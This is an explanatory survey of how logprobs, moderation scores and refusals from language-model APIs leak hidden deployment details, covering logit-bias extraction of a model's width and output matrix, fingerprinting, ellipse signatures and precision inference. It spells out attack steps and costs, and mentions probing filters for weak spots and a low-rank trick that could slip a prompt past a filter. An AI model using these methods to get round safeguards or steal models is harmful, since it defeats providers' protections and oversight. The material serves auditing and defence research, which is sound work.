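# What language models' uncertainty signals reveal about a deployment and its safeguards

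## Uncertainty signals and the parts of a deployment they depend on

A large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software uses these probabilities to choose one. Companies that sell access to such models through an API (an interface that other programs can call) sometimes return some of these probabilities along with the text. Some also return scores from the classifiers that screen text for harmful content. An *uncertainty signal* is any output that shows how sure a model or classifier is: a probability, a score, confidence stated in words, a refusal, or the variation in answers when someone asks the same question many times.

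Developers use uncertainty signals to catch doubtful answers or to route a message to a human reviewer. But the signals also depend on the *deployment configuration*, which is everything that shapes a served model's outputs, from its learned weights to the hardware it runs on. Users see very little of that configuration, but an outsider can infer some of the hidden parts by *probing*, which means sending chosen queries and examining the signals closely. Identifying a particular model or component from characteristic features of the outputs is called *fingerprinting*. Attackers use these methods to study a target, and customers use them when they suspect that the model behind the API is not the one they are paying for.

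### From prompt to token

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, describe the usual architecture. A neural network turns the prompt into an internal vector *h* of *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's hidden dimension, or width. Multiplying *h* by a large matrix *W*, with one row per vocabulary entry, gives each possible next token a raw score called a logit: *z = Wh*. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

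$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*T* is the sampling temperature. A log-probability, or logprob, is the natural logarithm of *p* at *T* = 1.

Suppose a model's vocabulary has three tokens, "yes", "no" and "maybe", with logits 2, 1 and 0. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 and the logprobs are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. At temperature *T* = 0.5, the probabilities sharpen to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At *T* = 2, they flatten to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. As *T* approaches zero, the software always picks the top token, which is called greedy decoding.

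Adding 5 to all three logits would change none of these probabilities, because the factor *e*⁵ appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels. Logprobs therefore determine the logits up to an unknown additive constant, and the difference between two logprobs equals the difference between their logits: log *p*ᵢ − log *p*ⱼ = *z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ. In the example, −0.41 minus −1.41 is 1, the difference between the first two logits.

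Some APIs also let the user change the logits. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its main interfaces, documents a logit bias setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the logits of chosen tokens before sampling. The setting is normally used to ban or force words, but it can also expose tokens that the API would otherwise leave out of its results. Suppose the API returns logprobs for only the two most likely tokens, and "maybe" is not one of them. A bias of 5 raises the logit of "maybe" from 0 to 5 and makes it the most likely token, with a logprob of −0.07, while the logprob of "yes" drops to −3.07. "Maybe" is now 3 above "yes", so subtracting the bias shows that its original logit was 2 below that of "yes".

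### What a user may see

The most detailed signal in common use is the list of *top-k logprobs*, the log-probabilities of the *k* most likely tokens at each position. OpenAI's interface allows *k* up to 20. If the sampled token falls outside the top 20, the interface returns a placeholder of −9999.0 instead of its logprob.

Safety classifiers also return scores. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) explains that the company's moderation model returns one overall flag, plus a yes/no flag and a score for each category of harm. The score runs from 0 to 1, and OpenAI's moderation guide describes it as the model's confidence that the category applies. Microsoft's *Harm categories* explains that Azure AI Content Safety instead returns a severity level from 0 to 7, which customers can reduce to the four values 0, 2, 4 and 6. Severity is meant to grade how bad the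 consequences of showing the content would be, so it is not strictly a confidence score. An outsider can still use it in much the same way to learn about the classifier, because it is a graded output that moves when the classifier changes.

Confidence stated in words ("I am about 80% sure") is generated like any other text, so the number does not have to match the token probabilities. A hidden instruction to sound decisive can also raise it.

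Refusals and abstentions are coarser signals. A model abstains when it gives an answer such as "I don't know" and refuses when it declines the request. A model's refusal and a filter's block can look alike on a chat page, but OpenAI's API distinguishes them. It puts the model's refusal in a separate field, with its own logprobs on request, and marks output removed by a content filter with the stop reason "content_filter".

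A user with no access to probabilities can still estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly and tallying the answers, and the same interface will generate up to 128 answers per request. The estimate has a standard error of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*n*), where *p* is the probability and *n* is the number of answers. For the "yes" token above, with a probability of 0.665, 128 answers give a standard error of about 4 percentage points. Reducing that to a tenth of a point would take roughly 223,000 answers, whereas a single logprob would give the probability in one call.

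### How each layer alters the signals

The logits depend most obviously on the weights. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that fine-tuning (further training on new examples) and storing the weights at lower precision typically alter all of them. The logits therefore shift even on prompts unrelated to the change. The *system prompt*, the hidden instructions that an operator places before the user's text, affects the logits through the input. The model computes *h* from the whole sequence, including the hidden instructions, so different instructions give different logits for the same question. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, on X.

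*Numerical precision*, the number format in which the model computes, has subtler effects. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions matters. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 1004 rounds down to 1000, but 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. A 16-bit format such as BF16 keeps fewer digits than the 32-bit FP32, so its rounding errors are larger. Whether these errors change the generated text depends on the difference between the two highest logits, which *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) calls the top-two logit gap. If the two are nearly tied, rounding can swap their order, and the model then continues from a different text.

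A classifier's scores can change with serving conditions such as numerical precision, even though it has no long text in which errors can build up. In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained 180 text classifiers and varied the serving conditions one at a time. Going from full precision to BF16 changed no labels for their standard BERT classifier. For a GPT-2 classifier that compares how likely the text is under each class, the same change flipped about one percent of labels and moved one of its scores by up to 0.56. The results show that a score can change while the label stays the same. They are weak evidence of how much a commercial moderation model's scores typically drift, because the study used BERT- and GPT-2-style models trained from scratch on public datasets, and the 0.56 shift is a maximum.

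Another part of the deployment is the serving software, or inference engine, that runs the weights. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open-weight models on five engines and a reference implementation, holding the weights, decoding settings and hardware constant. On a benchmark of school mathematics, the scores of one model, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B, ranged from 61.87% under an engine called Ollama to 78.47% under the reference implementation.

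Default settings contributed more to that headline figure than numerical differences between engines did. Ollama penalized repeated words by default, and switching the penalty off raised the score by 11.67 points. It also inserted an extra start-of-sequence token into the prompt, which lowered the score by 7.35 points when tested separately. For most engines, numerical drift changed the logprob of the top token by at most about 0.01 on average, or roughly 1% of the probability itself.

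Hardware affects logits through the same rounding. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* lists GPU architecture and the degree of tensor parallelism (how many GPUs share each matrix calculation) among the things logits depend on. Pape and colleagues repeated their comparison on another type of GPU and found a spread between engines of up to 17.2 points, close to their first result. They attributed the differences to software. But large services send successive requests to different GPUs, and they process several users' requests together in batches whose size changes with traffic. Kasa and colleagues found that changing only the batch shape altered no labels in full precision but shifted probability by up to 56.7 percentage points under BF16.

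Part of the variation a user sees comes from other users' traffic. Kasa and colleagues separate deployment-level factors, which an operator fixes once, from request-level factors such as batch size, which vary between calls. When they repeated an identical context, the logits were bit-for-bit identical. Outside the laboratory, nobody can keep the context constant. Chauvin and colleagues sent GPT-4.1 the single letter "x" for two weeks, and the logprobs fluctuated around their averages.

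*Sampling settings* change how often each answer appears but do not change logprobs, provided the service computes them at *T* = 1. *Safeguards* are the components that restrict or mark outputs. A filter may replace an answer altogether, while a watermark, which hides a statistical mark in the choice of words, shifts token frequencies. OpenAI's chat interface offers moderation in a "score" mode and a "block" mode, so the same classifier can produce either a set of scores or a missing answer. OpenAI also plans to keep upgrading the model behind its moderation service and warns customers that policies built on its scores may need recalibrating.

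### What counts as a leak

Let *C* stand for the configuration, as an outsider who does not know it would describe it: a set of possibilities with a probability for each. Let *S* be the signal that comes back from a chosen query. The signal leaks if *S* and *C* are statistically dependent, and mutual information measures by how much:

$$I(C;S) = \sum_{c,s} p(c,s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(c,s)}{p(c)\,p(s)}$$

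The result is the average drop, in bits, in the outsider's uncertainty about *C* after seeing *S*. It is zero exactly when *C* and *S* are independent.

Suppose a service runs one of two filters, each equally likely, and a certain query trips the first filter 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Observing whether the query trips the filter gives 0.53 bits of the one bit needed to identify which filter is running. A query that trips both filters equally often gives no information about which filter is running, even if the refusal is striking. Noise from batching reduces the information from a single query, because *S* then varies while *C* stays fixed, but repeating the query can average out much of the noise.

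Processing a signal *S* without further access to *C* cannot add information about *C*, a result called the data-processing inequality. For example, Microsoft's trimmed scale maps levels 0 and 1 to 0, levels 2 and 3 to 2, and so on, so the trimmed reading can never hold more information about the classifier than the full one. It can hold just as much if the configurations in question never differ within a merged pair of levels.

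A yes/no flag can reveal something about a deployment that the score beside it does not, because the threshold that turns the score into a flag is part of the configuration. In a forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a developer reported an image flagged for violence at a score of about 0.35. If the flag is a plain cut-off on the score, the threshold for violence was at or below that score.

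A signal with *m* possible values carries at most log₂ *m* bits of information about the configuration per query. It reaches that maximum only when every value is equally likely and the configuration fully determines which one appears.

| Response | Possible values | Most that one query can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no decision | 2 | 1 bit |
| Trimmed severity scale (0, 2, 4, 6) | 4 | 2 bits |
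| Full severity scale (0 to 7) | 8 | 3 bits |
| Score with two decimals (0.00 to 1.00) | 101 | about 6.7 bits |

Two-decimal scores of this kind appear in the sample output in OpenAI's documentation for its guardrails software. The raw moderation service returns more digits; the score in the forum thread was 0.3499081751897355. A moderation result also covers thirteen categories, so the category flags can carry at most 13 bits and two-decimal scores at most about 87 bits. The actual amounts are far lower because most categories score near zero on most inputs.

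A coarse signal only slows an outsider down, because the information from each query adds up. Telling 500 equally likely models apart takes about 9 bits, which requires at least nine yes/no answers, three severity ratings or two scores given to two decimal places, and in practice more of each.

### Levels of access and who probes

Four levels of access recur in the research. With *full logits*, the user sees the raw score of every token, as anyone running their own copy of an open-weight model can. With *top-k logprobs*, the user sees the log probabilities of only the k most likely tokens, and with a *top-1 logprob*, only that of the most likely token. With *text-only access*, the user sees the generated text and no numbers.

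Logit bias narrows the difference between these levels, but using it this way takes many queries. For a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that an outsider could rebuild the full distribution for one prompt in 20,000 calls if the API returns the top five logprobs, since each call reveals five tokens' values. The same formula gives 100,000 calls if the API returns only the top logprob, but this figure is theoretical because the method is prone to rounding errors. If the API allows logit bias but returns no logprobs, they estimate 800,000 calls.

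People make such calls for different reasons. An attacker may look for a filter's weak spots or the text of a system prompt. Competitors want the architectural details and parameters that providers guard as trade secrets. A customer usually wants only one bit of information, whether the model is still the same. Chauvin and colleagues note that a provider might quietly serve a compressed version to save costs or switch to a lighter model at peak hours. They add that researchers need reproducible experiments, and that regulators assess a system once and then assume that the API keeps serving it.

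Customers could in principle rely on the provider to announce changes. OpenAI's interface has a field for this, a "system fingerprint" that represents the backend configuration, but the company now marks it as deprecated. Pape and colleagues want providers to include such fingerprints so that users can track backend changes. Without them, auditors have to make the same measurements an attacker would. Finlayson and colleagues argue that providers may therefore prefer to treat the exposure as a feature and leave it in place.

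## How log-probabilities reveal a model's output layer

The exposure that Finlayson and colleagues describe comes from the last step of the model's computation, *z = Wh*. The matrix *W* has *v* rows and *d* columns, and in most models the vocabulary size *v* is far larger than the width *d*. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's LLaMA models, which have 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192. Because *d* is smaller than *v*, the model's outputs can vary in at most *d* of the *v* possible dimensions, and anyone who collects enough outputs can work out *d* and much of *W*.

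### Why the outputs lie in a small subspace

Call the columns of *W* *w*₁ to *w*_d, and the entries of the internal vector *h*₁ to *h*_d. Matrix multiplication then gives

$$z = h_1 w_1 + h_2 w_2 + \dots + h_d w_d$$

Every logit vector is a weighted sum of the same *d* columns. The prompt and the rest of the network affect only the coefficients *h*₁ to *h*_d, so although each vector has *v* entries, all the logit vectors lie in a subspace with at most *d* dimensions.

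The pattern can still be recovered after the softmax, because a prompt's logprobs differ from its logits only by a constant that is the same for every token. Subtracting the mean of all *v* logprobs from each one removes this constant and gives the same result as centring the logits. Centring is linear, so the centred vectors also lie in a subspace with at most *d* dimensions.

Suppose the three-token model from the previous section has a width of one, and *W* is the single column (2, 1, 0) for "yes", "no" and "maybe". The internal vector is then a single number *h*.

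| *h* | Logits | Probabilities | Centred logprobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1, 0, −1 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 2, 0, −2 |
| −1 | −2, −1, 0 | 0.090, 0.245, 0.665 | −1, 0, 1 |

All the centred vectors are multiples of (1, 0, −1), so they lie on one line. Three probabilities that sum to one can normally vary in two directions, but this model's can vary in only one. No prompt could make it return 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, because the centred logprobs would be (0.46, −0.23, −0.23), and that vector is off the line. Anyone who received those probabilities would know that they came from a model with a different *W*.

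The line also lets an outsider fill in missing values. If the logprob of "yes" is 1.5 above that of "no", then the logprob of "maybe" must be 1.5 below it.

### Rebuilding a full distribution

To find the subspace, an outsider needs the logprobs of many tokens for each prompt, and the API returns only the top *k*. The previous section showed how a logit bias can bring one hidden token into view. The same trick works for the whole vocabulary:

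1. Send the prompt with no bias, and record the most likely token *R* and its logprob, log *p*_R.
2. Send the prompt again with a large bias *β* on *k* − 1 other tokens. If *β* is larger than any gap between logits, these tokens take the first *k* − 1 places in the results and *R* takes the last.
3. Work out each token's original logprob from the biased values, marked here with a prime:

$$\log p_i = \log p'_i - \beta - \log p'_R + \log p_R$$

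4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the next *k* − 1 tokens until the vocabulary runs out.

The formula works because the bias changes the softmax's denominator by the same factor for every token. Subtracting one biased logprob from another cancels that factor. For "maybe" in the earlier example, where the bias was 5 and *R* was "yes", the formula gives −0.07 − 5 + 3.07 − 0.41 = −2.41.

Each call reveals the log-probabilities of *k* − 1 tokens, so a full distribution takes *v*/(*k* − 1) calls, or 25,000 for a vocabulary of 100,000 and *k* = 5. The 20,000-call figure in the previous section comes from a variant that has no reference token and uses all five places for new tokens. That variant has to multiply *e*^β by one minus the sum of the biased probabilities. When *β* is 100, *e*^β is about 2.7 × 10⁴³ and the sum is so close to one that rounding destroys the difference.

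Carlini and colleagues' reference-token method recovered logits to 23 bits of precision using 0.25 calls per logit. A method without a reference token should have needed only 0.2 calls per logit, but it took 0.64 in practice because some calls had to be repeated with a different bias. It also reached only 11.5 bits of precision.

OpenAI's API did not always return the same logprobs for the same call. Finlayson and colleagues treated each response as a random pick from *n* slightly different distributions, which might come from copies of the model on different hardware. To tell the copies apart, they left the two most likely tokens unbiased. The difference between those two logprobs stays the same whatever bias the other tokens receive, so it identifies the copy that answered. This method uses one more place in the results and raises the average number of calls to *nv*/(*k* − 2), or about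 133,000 if there are four copies.

Once an outsider has *d* independent full distributions, getting later ones takes far fewer API calls because every other output is a combination of those *d*. The outsider then only needs to measure the log-probabilities of *d* tokens for a new prompt and solve for the rest. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this takes about 800 calls for a model with a width of 4,096. They estimate that collecting the first 4,096 distributions would cost $512 if the API is consistent and $2,724 if it is not, and they note that one person could do this and share the result. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) uses the same compression to help recover hidden prompts.

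An outsider who wants only the width can use any fixed set of more than *d* tokens instead of the whole vocabulary and will almost always get the same answer. Carlini and colleagues also found a way to get several distributions from one call. They put a large bias on one token, so that the model wrote it repeatedly, and a slightly smaller bias on four others to keep them in the top five each time. Each repetition lengthened the text and so acted as a new prompt.

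### Finding the width

Suppose an outsider collects logit vectors for *n* prompts and makes them the columns of a matrix *Q*. Then *Q* equals *WH*, where the columns of *H* are the internal vectors for those prompts. The rank of *Q*, which is the number of linearly independent columns, cannot exceed *d*, so it grows with each new prompt until it reaches *d* and then stays there.

Rounding errors push every vector slightly out of the subspace, which complicates the count. A singular value decomposition deals with this by splitting the matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how far the data extend along it. For the three centred vectors in the table above, the singular values are 3.46, 0 and 0, so the width is one. In real data, the zeros become small positive numbers. Carlini and colleagues therefore list the singular values from largest to smallest,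 find the one that is the largest multiple of the next, and take its position in the list as the width.

An experiment on Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, demonstrated this. With 1,024 or 1,536 prompts, all the singular values were large and there was no sharp drop. With 2,560 prompts, a sharp drop appeared at about the 2,048th value, and it stayed there as the number of prompts increased.

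In tests on six open models, the method estimated the width to within one dimension for five. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it estimated 757 dimensions, though the nominal width is 768. A direct examination of the model's internal vectors showed that it barely used the other 11. The method therefore measures how many dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be fewer than its specification lists.

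With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues then tested five of its production models that were available on 1 January 2024. They found widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002, for one or two dollars each. They also recovered the widths of two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo, for about $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed all five widths but asked the researchers not to publish the two for gpt-3.5-turbo.

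Finlayson and colleagues published their own estimate of gpt-3.5-turbo's width. In February 2024, they collected nearly 6,000 distributions from the model and found that the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are traditionally powers of two and faulty data can only add dimensions. If 504 of the distributions were corrupt, for example, a model with a width of 4,096 would appear to have one of 4,600.

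The guess is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Finlayson and colleagues did not identify any corrupt distributions, and many models break the power-of-two convention, including OpenAI's babbage-002, with a width of 1,536, and LLaMA models with widths of 5,120 and 6,656. OpenAI's confirmation does not help either, because the number is secret and the confirmed versions of gpt-3.5-turbo did not include the one they tested. The measurement supports only an upper limit of about 4,650 on the effective width.

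These measurements also assume that the provider returns unaltered values. A provider could distort the results by adding noise or fake dimensions, and *Can Watermarking Techniques Help Prevent LLM Model Stealing?* (2026) proposes a watermark-like perturbation of the logits for this purpose.

### Recovering the matrix itself

The decomposition that reveals the width also reveals *W* up to multiplication by an unknown *d* × *d* matrix *G*. If *Q* = *UΣVᵀ*, where *Σ* holds the singular values, then *UΣ* = *WG*. Some of this ambiguity is unavoidable. For any rotation *S*, (*WS*⁻¹)(*Sh*) = *Wh*, so rotating *W* and the rest of the network to match would leave the outputs unchanged for every prompt.

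Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole projection matrix *W* of ada for $4 and that of babbage for $12, both up to *G*. Checking the result required OpenAI's real weights, and the comparison used the *G* that gave the best match. The typical error per entry was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage, compared with about 0.02 for a randomly initialised matrix in their tests on open models. They estimated that extracting the matrices of the two gpt-3.5-turbo versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not extract them. OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs after the researchers disclosed the attack to them.

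Logprobs leave a second ambiguity. Adding the same row of numbers to every row of *W* shifts all the logits for a prompt equally, and the softmax cancels the shift. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (2026) shows that the API's arithmetic can sometimes remove this ambiguity.

The method relies on how computers round numbers. Floating-point numbers have a fixed number of digits, so the gaps between neighbouring numbers grow as the numbers get larger. With three significant digits, 997 + 2 gives 999, but 1,000 + 2 rounds back to 1,000. The effect of adding a small bias to a logit therefore depends on the logit's absolute size. A user who varies the bias and watches which token the model picks can find the point where the gaps change and use it to work out the logit's absolute value. This works only under certain conditions on the arithmetic and the range of the logits, and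 the supporting experiments were controlled.

No comparable method recovers the layers below *W*. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack to those layers, because they are non-linear. Khilar (2026), in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, argues that much of the information about them is missing from the outputs. In a toy model with a width of 64, whose inputs varied in only eight dimensions, Khilar found that 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in the matrix applied to those inputs could change without affecting any output. The proportion depends on how few dimensions the inputs use, so it is weak evidence about production models. Khilar leaves a proof for realistic architectures as an open problem.

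A related pattern extends beyond the next token. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) built matrices of logits with a row for each opening text and a column for each pairing of a continuation with a possible next token. For a wide range of open models, matrices of much lower rank closely approximated the originals. The shape of *W* does not explain this result, because it constrains only one token at a time.

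Golowich and colleagues used the pattern to answer a prompt without sending it to the model. They expressed the prompt as a combination of unrelated or even nonsensical prompts, then combined the model's outputs for those. On the small open model OLMo-1b, this produced coherent text. They warn that the method could get around a prompt filter, because the real prompt never passes through it.

### What the width says about size

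Providers often keep the parameter count secret, and the width gives only a rough idea of it. A layer of a classic transformer with width *d* has about 12*d*² parameters, so *L* layers have about 12*Ld*². A model with a width of 4,096 and 32 layers would therefore have about 6.4 billion parameters in those layers. Doubling the number of layers would double that total without changing the width.

Designers tend to increase width and depth together. LLaMA 7B and Pythia 6.9B both have a width of 4,096, while LLaMA 65B has a width of 8,192. Unusually wide or narrow models often perform worse, so Finlayson and colleagues used this pattern to suggest that gpt-3.5-turbo had about 7 billion active parameters.

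That estimate is uncertain because it depends on the 4,096 guess, and it covers only the parameters that the model uses for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several alternative blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only some of them. Adding experts increases the total number of parameters without changing the width, so the total for gpt-3.5-turbo could be much higher than 7 billion.

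Researchers have since looked for other ways to estimate a model's size. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) aims to estimate depth and parameter count as well as width. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates parameter count from how many facts a model has stored. It does not use ordinary benchmark scores for this because newer models reach the same scores with far fewer parameters.

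*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) tests models on text that almost every developer trains on, such as religious texts and classic literature. The method gives a model fragments of these texts and checks how often it predicts the next word correctly. The number of parameters limits how much a model can memorise, so a good score implies a minimum size. The method cannot give a maximum, because a large model may have memorised less than it could. Unlike the width attack, it needs no logprobs.

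### The subspace as a signature

Two models with the same width almost never share a subspace, so the subspace can identify a model. Finlayson and colleagues tested this with training checkpoints of Pythia-70m. They took one output from the checkpoint at step 120,000 and tried to rebuild it from the outputs of various checkpoints. This worked only with outputs from the checkpoint that had produced it, and not with those from the checkpoints just before and after. A single full distribution can therefore be enough to identify which of several known models produced it, even if the prompt is unknown.

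Yang and Wu (2024), in *A Fingerprint for Large Language Models*, propose using this linear signature to prove ownership. A developer who suspects that someone is serving a stolen copy of a model can collect logits from the suspect's API and check whether they lie in the subspace of the original *W*. Finlayson and colleagues suggest the same check to catch a company that sells access to an open model in violation of its licence and hides the model's identity with a system prompt. A match is strong evidence, but a mismatch proves little because slight fine-tuning of *W* would move the subspace.

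The signature can also show customers what kind of change a provider has made. Finlayson and colleagues give a table of interpretations, which assumes that the customer measures both the logits for fixed prompts and the subspace at two different times:

| Logits | Subspace | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | New hidden prompt or partial fine-tune |
| Different | Differs by a low-rank change | LoRA update |
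| Different | Different | Full fine-tune |

A new hidden prompt changes *h* but not *W*, so the logits move within the same subspace. A fine-tune that leaves *W* alone has the same effect, so the customer cannot use this test to tell the two apart. A full fine-tune and a switch to another model both change *W*, and the customer would need a reference copy of the likely replacement to tell which had happened.

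LoRA is a lightweight form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. If a provider applies it to *W*, the difference between the old and new matrices has low rank. Finlayson and colleagues had no efficient algorithm to detect this, so that row of the table is untested. Many LoRA updates would not produce this difference anyway, because an update that changes only the inner layers leaves *W* unchanged and looks like a new hidden prompt.

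In practice, "same" must also allow for some variation, because logprobs fluctuate even when nobody has announced a change, as the GPT-4.1 measurements in the previous section showed.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers the subspace as a way for customers to test whether a provider has substituted another model. It judges the test impractical because no well-known provider returns full logprobs. It also says that monitoring the subspace would detect hidden system prompts. But a system prompt does not change the subspace, so a customer would also have to compare the logits to detect one.

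### The ellipse signature

The linear signature is easy to forge, because an outsider who has collected enough outputs to find a model's subspace can adjust any other model's logprobs to lie in it. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2026) describes a second constraint that is much harder to forge.

It comes from the normalisation step that nearly all current models apply just before *W*. A common version, RMSNorm, divides a vector *x* by the root mean square of its entries:

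$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\varepsilon + \frac{1}{d}\sum_i x_i^2}}$$

The small constant *ε* prevents division by zero. If we ignore its slight effect, every normalised vector has the same length, so they all lie on a sphere. The model then scales each entry by a learned factor, adds a learned shift, and multiplies by *W*. These operations stretch, rotate and move the sphere into an ellipsoid, which Finlayson and colleagues call an ellipse, however many dimensions it has.

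With a width of two, the sphere is a circle. Suppose the model stretches it by a factor of 3 in the first direction only. The normalised vector (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1 because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, becomes (1.8, 0.8). A verifier checks an output by reversing the stretch and measuring the length, which is 1 for (1.8, 0.8). A forger who knew only the subspace might submit (1.8, 0.5). Reversing the stretch gives (0.6, 0.5), which has a length of about 0.78. The linear test would accept both outputs, but the ellipse test would reject the forgery.

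For a real model, the verifier centres the logprobs and reverses the effect of *W*, the shift and the scaling. This requires only one full distribution and the parameters of the final layers, not the prompt or the rest of the network.

Finlayson and colleagues tested the check on outputs from Olmo 2 7B, an earlier checkpoint of Olmo 2, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and gpt-oss 20B. They first moved each model's outputs into the other models' subspaces so that the linear signature would no longer distinguish them. Each output was still several orders of magnitude closer to the ellipse of the model that produced it than to any other model's ellipse. The check even distinguished the two Olmo 2 checkpoints.

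An outsider can also find out which normalisation step a model uses. LayerNorm, the main alternative to RMSNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry before scaling, which removes one dimension. A learned shift normally hides this loss. Carlini and colleagues removed the shift by subtracting the average response from every response, then measured the width again. A drop of one meant that the model used LayerNorm, and they found this drop for both ada and babbage.

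Every known method of forging the ellipse signature requires an outsider to recover the ellipse from the model's outputs. An ellipse in *d* dimensions has *d*(*d* + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one equation for solving them. Five outputs are enough in two dimensions, but a model with a width of 4,096 requires about 8.4 million. Recovering the subspace takes only about 4,096 outputs.

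Each output also takes many calls if the API reveals only a few logprobs at a time, so the total number of calls grows slightly faster than *d*³. The forger must then solve for all the coefficients. With the methods Finlayson and colleagues used, this takes time proportional to *d*⁶, so doubling the width multiplies the time by 64.

They recovered the ellipse of a one-million-parameter model with a width of 64, and timed the calculation for widths of up to 256 on 64 processors. From this they estimated the cost for larger models, using OpenAI's prices from September 2025:

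| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Cost of calls | Calculation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1.2 million | $1,056 | 4 years |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10.8 million | $150,699 | no estimate |
| Llama 3 70B | 8,192 | 33.6 million | about $16.5 million | 16,167 years |

The price for Llama 3 70B is hypothetical and assumes that calls cost as much as those to OpenAI's gpt-4-turbo. The times are even less certain, since they extend a curve from a width of 256 to 8,192, and Finlayson and colleagues say they are meant only to give an intuition. For the smallest model, a cost of $1,056 and four years of computing on one machine would not stop a determined forger with more hardware, if the calculation can be divided up.

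The protection against forgery is also unproven. Finlayson and colleagues tried to recover the ellipse faster, but graphics processors ran out of memory and approximate methods were too inaccurate. They cannot rule out a faster algorithm, or a way to produce new points on the ellipse without recovering it first. Cryptographers usually want the computation needed for forgery to grow exponentially, but here it grows only as a power of the model's width.

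Even so, Finlayson and colleagues think the signature could help settle disputes. A provider would give the parameters of its ellipse to a trusted third party. If a user later claimed that the model had produced a harmful answer and the provider denied it, the third party could check the logprobs that came with the answer.

A dishonest user could still save genuine logprobs from many different calls and arrange them to form a text the model never wrote. The third party could catch this with a database of every output the provider had returned, which would be expensive. It could also try to reconstruct the preceding text from each set of logprobs and check whether the results are consistent with each other.

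The scheme requires logprobs, and Finlayson and colleagues report that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still offering them, for a handful of models and only through workarounds. If an API returns fewer than *d* logprobs, the verifier can sometimes rule a model out but cannot confirm it. A constant temperature setting interferes less with verification because it moves every output the same distance from the ellipse. A provider can remove the signature entirely by altering the logprobs before returning them.

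## How outputs reveal numerical precision, serving software, hardware and sampling settings

The subspace and ellipse signatures come from a model's weights, so they stay almost the same whichever machine runs the model. Rounding errors, however, depend on the machine and its software. They leave small irregularities in the logprobs and occasionally change the text, which an outsider can use to infer the number format, the inference engine and the type of GPU. Sampling settings have a larger effect on the output because they directly change how often each answer appears.

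### Floating-point grids

A floating-point number has three parts: a sign, an exponent that sets the power of two, and a mantissa that sets the position between that power and the next. For example, 2.125 is +1.0625 × 2¹. BF16 has seven mantissa bits, so it can represent 2⁷ = 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. The spacing is 1/128 between 1 and 2, 1/64 between 2 and 4, and 1/8 between 16 and 32. Each format has its own grid of possible values, which gets coarser further from zero.

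| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Spacing just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 0.00098 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 0.0078 |
| FP8 E4M3 | 4 | 3 | 0.125 |
| FP8 E5M2 | 5 | 2 | 0.25 |

BF16 has the same number of exponent bits as FP32 and covers the same range. Every BF16 number is also an FP32 number whose last 16 mantissa bits are zero.

### Recovering the precision of the logits

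APIs usually return logprobs in FP32, even if the model produced its logits in a coarser format. Zhang, Rando and colleagues, in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, show that an outsider can identify the original format from 20 logprobs returned by a single call. The method looks for the constant that separates the logprobs from the logits, called *w* here:

$$\log p_i = z_i - w, \qquad w = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

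The logits *z* lie on the grid of values that the model's number format can represent. The software computes *w* in FP32, and subtracting *w* from the logits to get logprobs moves every value off that grid. But all the logprobs from one prediction share the same *w*, so anyone who finds *w* can add it back and see the grid again.

Trying all 4.3 billion FP32 values of *w* would take hours, but assuming a format for the logits and testing that assumption takes milliseconds. If the logits are in BF16, which has 16 bits, then the first logit is one of at most 65,536 values, and each value gives one candidate for *w*. A candidate remains possible only if adding it to every logprob gives a number that BF16 can represent.

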